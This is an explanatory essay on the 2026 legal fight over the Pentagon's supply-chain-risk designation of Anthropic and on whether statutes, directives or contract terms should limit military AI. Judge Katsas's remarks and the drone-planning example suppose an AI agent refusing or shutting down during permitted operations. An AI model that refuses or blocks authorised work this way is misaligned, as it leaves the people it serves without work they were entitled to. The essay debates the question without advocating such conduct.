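Without a statute, the strictest written limits on some of the Pentagon's AI came from a supplier. In 2024 the Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and Claude later supplied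 the language functions in Maven.

Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling, describes the events that followed.

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The phrase conflicted with the first exclusion, because US law and policy allow some autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

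On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic learned of the decision by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. President Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

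### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She found that its products were not a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

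Lin reasoned in part that the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Immediately after taking action against Anthropic, the department kept negotiating a contract with it and told the company that they were "very close". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, for sensitive uses. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

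In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson thought Hegseth had gone much too far.

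The appeals court judges divided the same way on 25 September, upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

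The rulings concern different laws, so both can remain in force. Together they allow a defence contractor to use Claude for civilian customers but not for Pentagon work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress had required.

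*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the case as continuing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for this forecast, since they do not show how often the court refused such requests.

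### The case for elected government

The Pentagon's best argument is that whoever sets the limits on American forces should answer to the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse him money, but neither can dismiss a company's board. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, the limits would depend on which company had won a contract.

Such limits could also cause trouble during an operation. Suppose the commander in the valley asks a planning agent to set the search box and the abort conditions for her eight drones. It is unclear whether that counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", since the agent does not fire anything but the drones will choose their own targets. If the agent refuses, or the supplier later objects, she may lose an hour she needs. Thayer (2026) makes this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute,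 a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he does not accept that a supplier of essential AI may keep control over lawful military uses.

This is a strong reason for the Pentagon not to rely on a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but a weaker reason to call that supplier a security risk. The department could have let the contract lapse and bought another model, or negotiated a clear definition, a notice period and a guarantee against sudden withdrawal. The danger Katsas described would come from restrictions built into the model or from a supplier's power to cut off access, since a contract clause does not by itself stop software from working. The department can test for built-in restrictions and negotiate over access.

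If language models are as unpredictable as the judges' remarks suggest, the Pentagon has reason to distrust Anthropic's model, but Anthropic has the same reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. Other companies' language models are also hard to predict, so unpredictability alone cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's.

### The case for a supplier's refusal

Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to Reuters, and it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Outside studies of simulated crises and of agents on long tasks support the claim about reliability, but they tested models on advice and office work, not on recognizing trucks. The evidence is therefore stronger against letting such a model direct a whole attack than against using it for one narrow step.

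A supplier also knows things its customer does not, such as which inputs cause the model to make errors and which tests it failed before release. A manufacturer that knew its fuses failed in the cold would be right to refuse to sell them for an Arctic war, even if the army insisted that the purchase was lawful. When Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, no statute or directive would have prevented the use of its model in an autonomous weapon that senior officials had approved.

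But a supplier's refusal is weak protection. The company can change its mind, and Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers once. The company is also under commercial pressure to give in, since it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business shortly before it plans to sell shares to the public. The army can also buy an equally unreliable model from a competitor that sets fewer conditions, in which case the weapon would still use AI.

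Anthropic also has different reasons for its two exclusions. It excludes autonomous weapons because current models aren't reliable enough, so good enough test results should eventually end that objection. Its objection to mass surveillance is about rights, and a more accurate model would make the surveillance worse.

### The case for a statute

The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues that Congress should use the fiscal 2027 defence bill to set guardrails that protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. A statute would apply to every supplier's software and every secretary of war. Lawmakers would have to defend it in public, which answers the Pentagon's complaint about unelected companies.

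The Pentagon's contract language strengthens this argument. If suppliers must accept "any lawful use", the law becomes the only outside limit on how the armed forces use the models. When Congress prohibits a use, every such contract excludes it from that day without renegotiation. People who believe that elected government should decide have no reason in principle to object to limits set by Congress.

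Opponents of statutory limits can object that Congress passes one defence act a year, while AI companies release new models every few weeks. A law that named a confidence threshold or a type of software would soon be out of date. The Senate committee avoided that problem by borrowing the directive's flexible language, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no easier to enforce in a statute than in a directive. Enforcement is also harder because much of the conduct is secret and American courts rarely second-guess military decisions in wartime.

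### Who can change, check and enforce each limit

| | Pentagon directive | Statute | Supplier's contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The department's leaders, who must then tell Congress | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The supplier and the department by agreement, or either one when the contract ends |
| Who can check compliance | The department's reviewers and testers, and auditors working for Congress | The same people, plus congressional committees with power over the budget | The supplier, as far as the department lets it see secret work |
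| What happens on breach | Officials can discipline staff or withdraw approval, but may also grant a waiver | Congress can hold hearings or cut funds, and courts can sometimes intervene | The supplier can sue or end the service, and the department can replace it |

Suppose an army wants the drones in the valley to attack soldiers on foot as well as launchers. Directive 3000.09 does not forbid this. The army would need new tests and probably a new senior review, but in an urgent case the deputy secretary could waive the review and inform Congress. If a law banned such attacks, the army would have to persuade both chambers to change it, which could take months and would attract attention. If only a supplier's terms prohibited them, the army could use another company's software once engineers had installed and tested it.

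A supplier might not learn that its limits had been breached. Its staff cannot inspect a secret operation unless the Pentagon allows it, and the software may receive much the same order to track launchers whether people or drones will act on the answer. The Pentagon can see everything its forces do but has an interest in finding that they complied. Congressional auditors are more independent than the Pentagon and have better access than a supplier, but their reports can arrive long after the strike.

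Statutes are therefore best for the few rules that should survive a change of defense secretary or a military setback, such as the ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons and the duty to keep records of how software selected a target. Directives are better for details that change with the technology, such as how closely an object must match a launcher and which tests a software update requires. Contracts are best for making suppliers disclose known weaknesses and state what they will not support. These terms do the least harm if the supplier must settle them before signing, while the army can still choose another model, and cannot add more once troops depend on the software.
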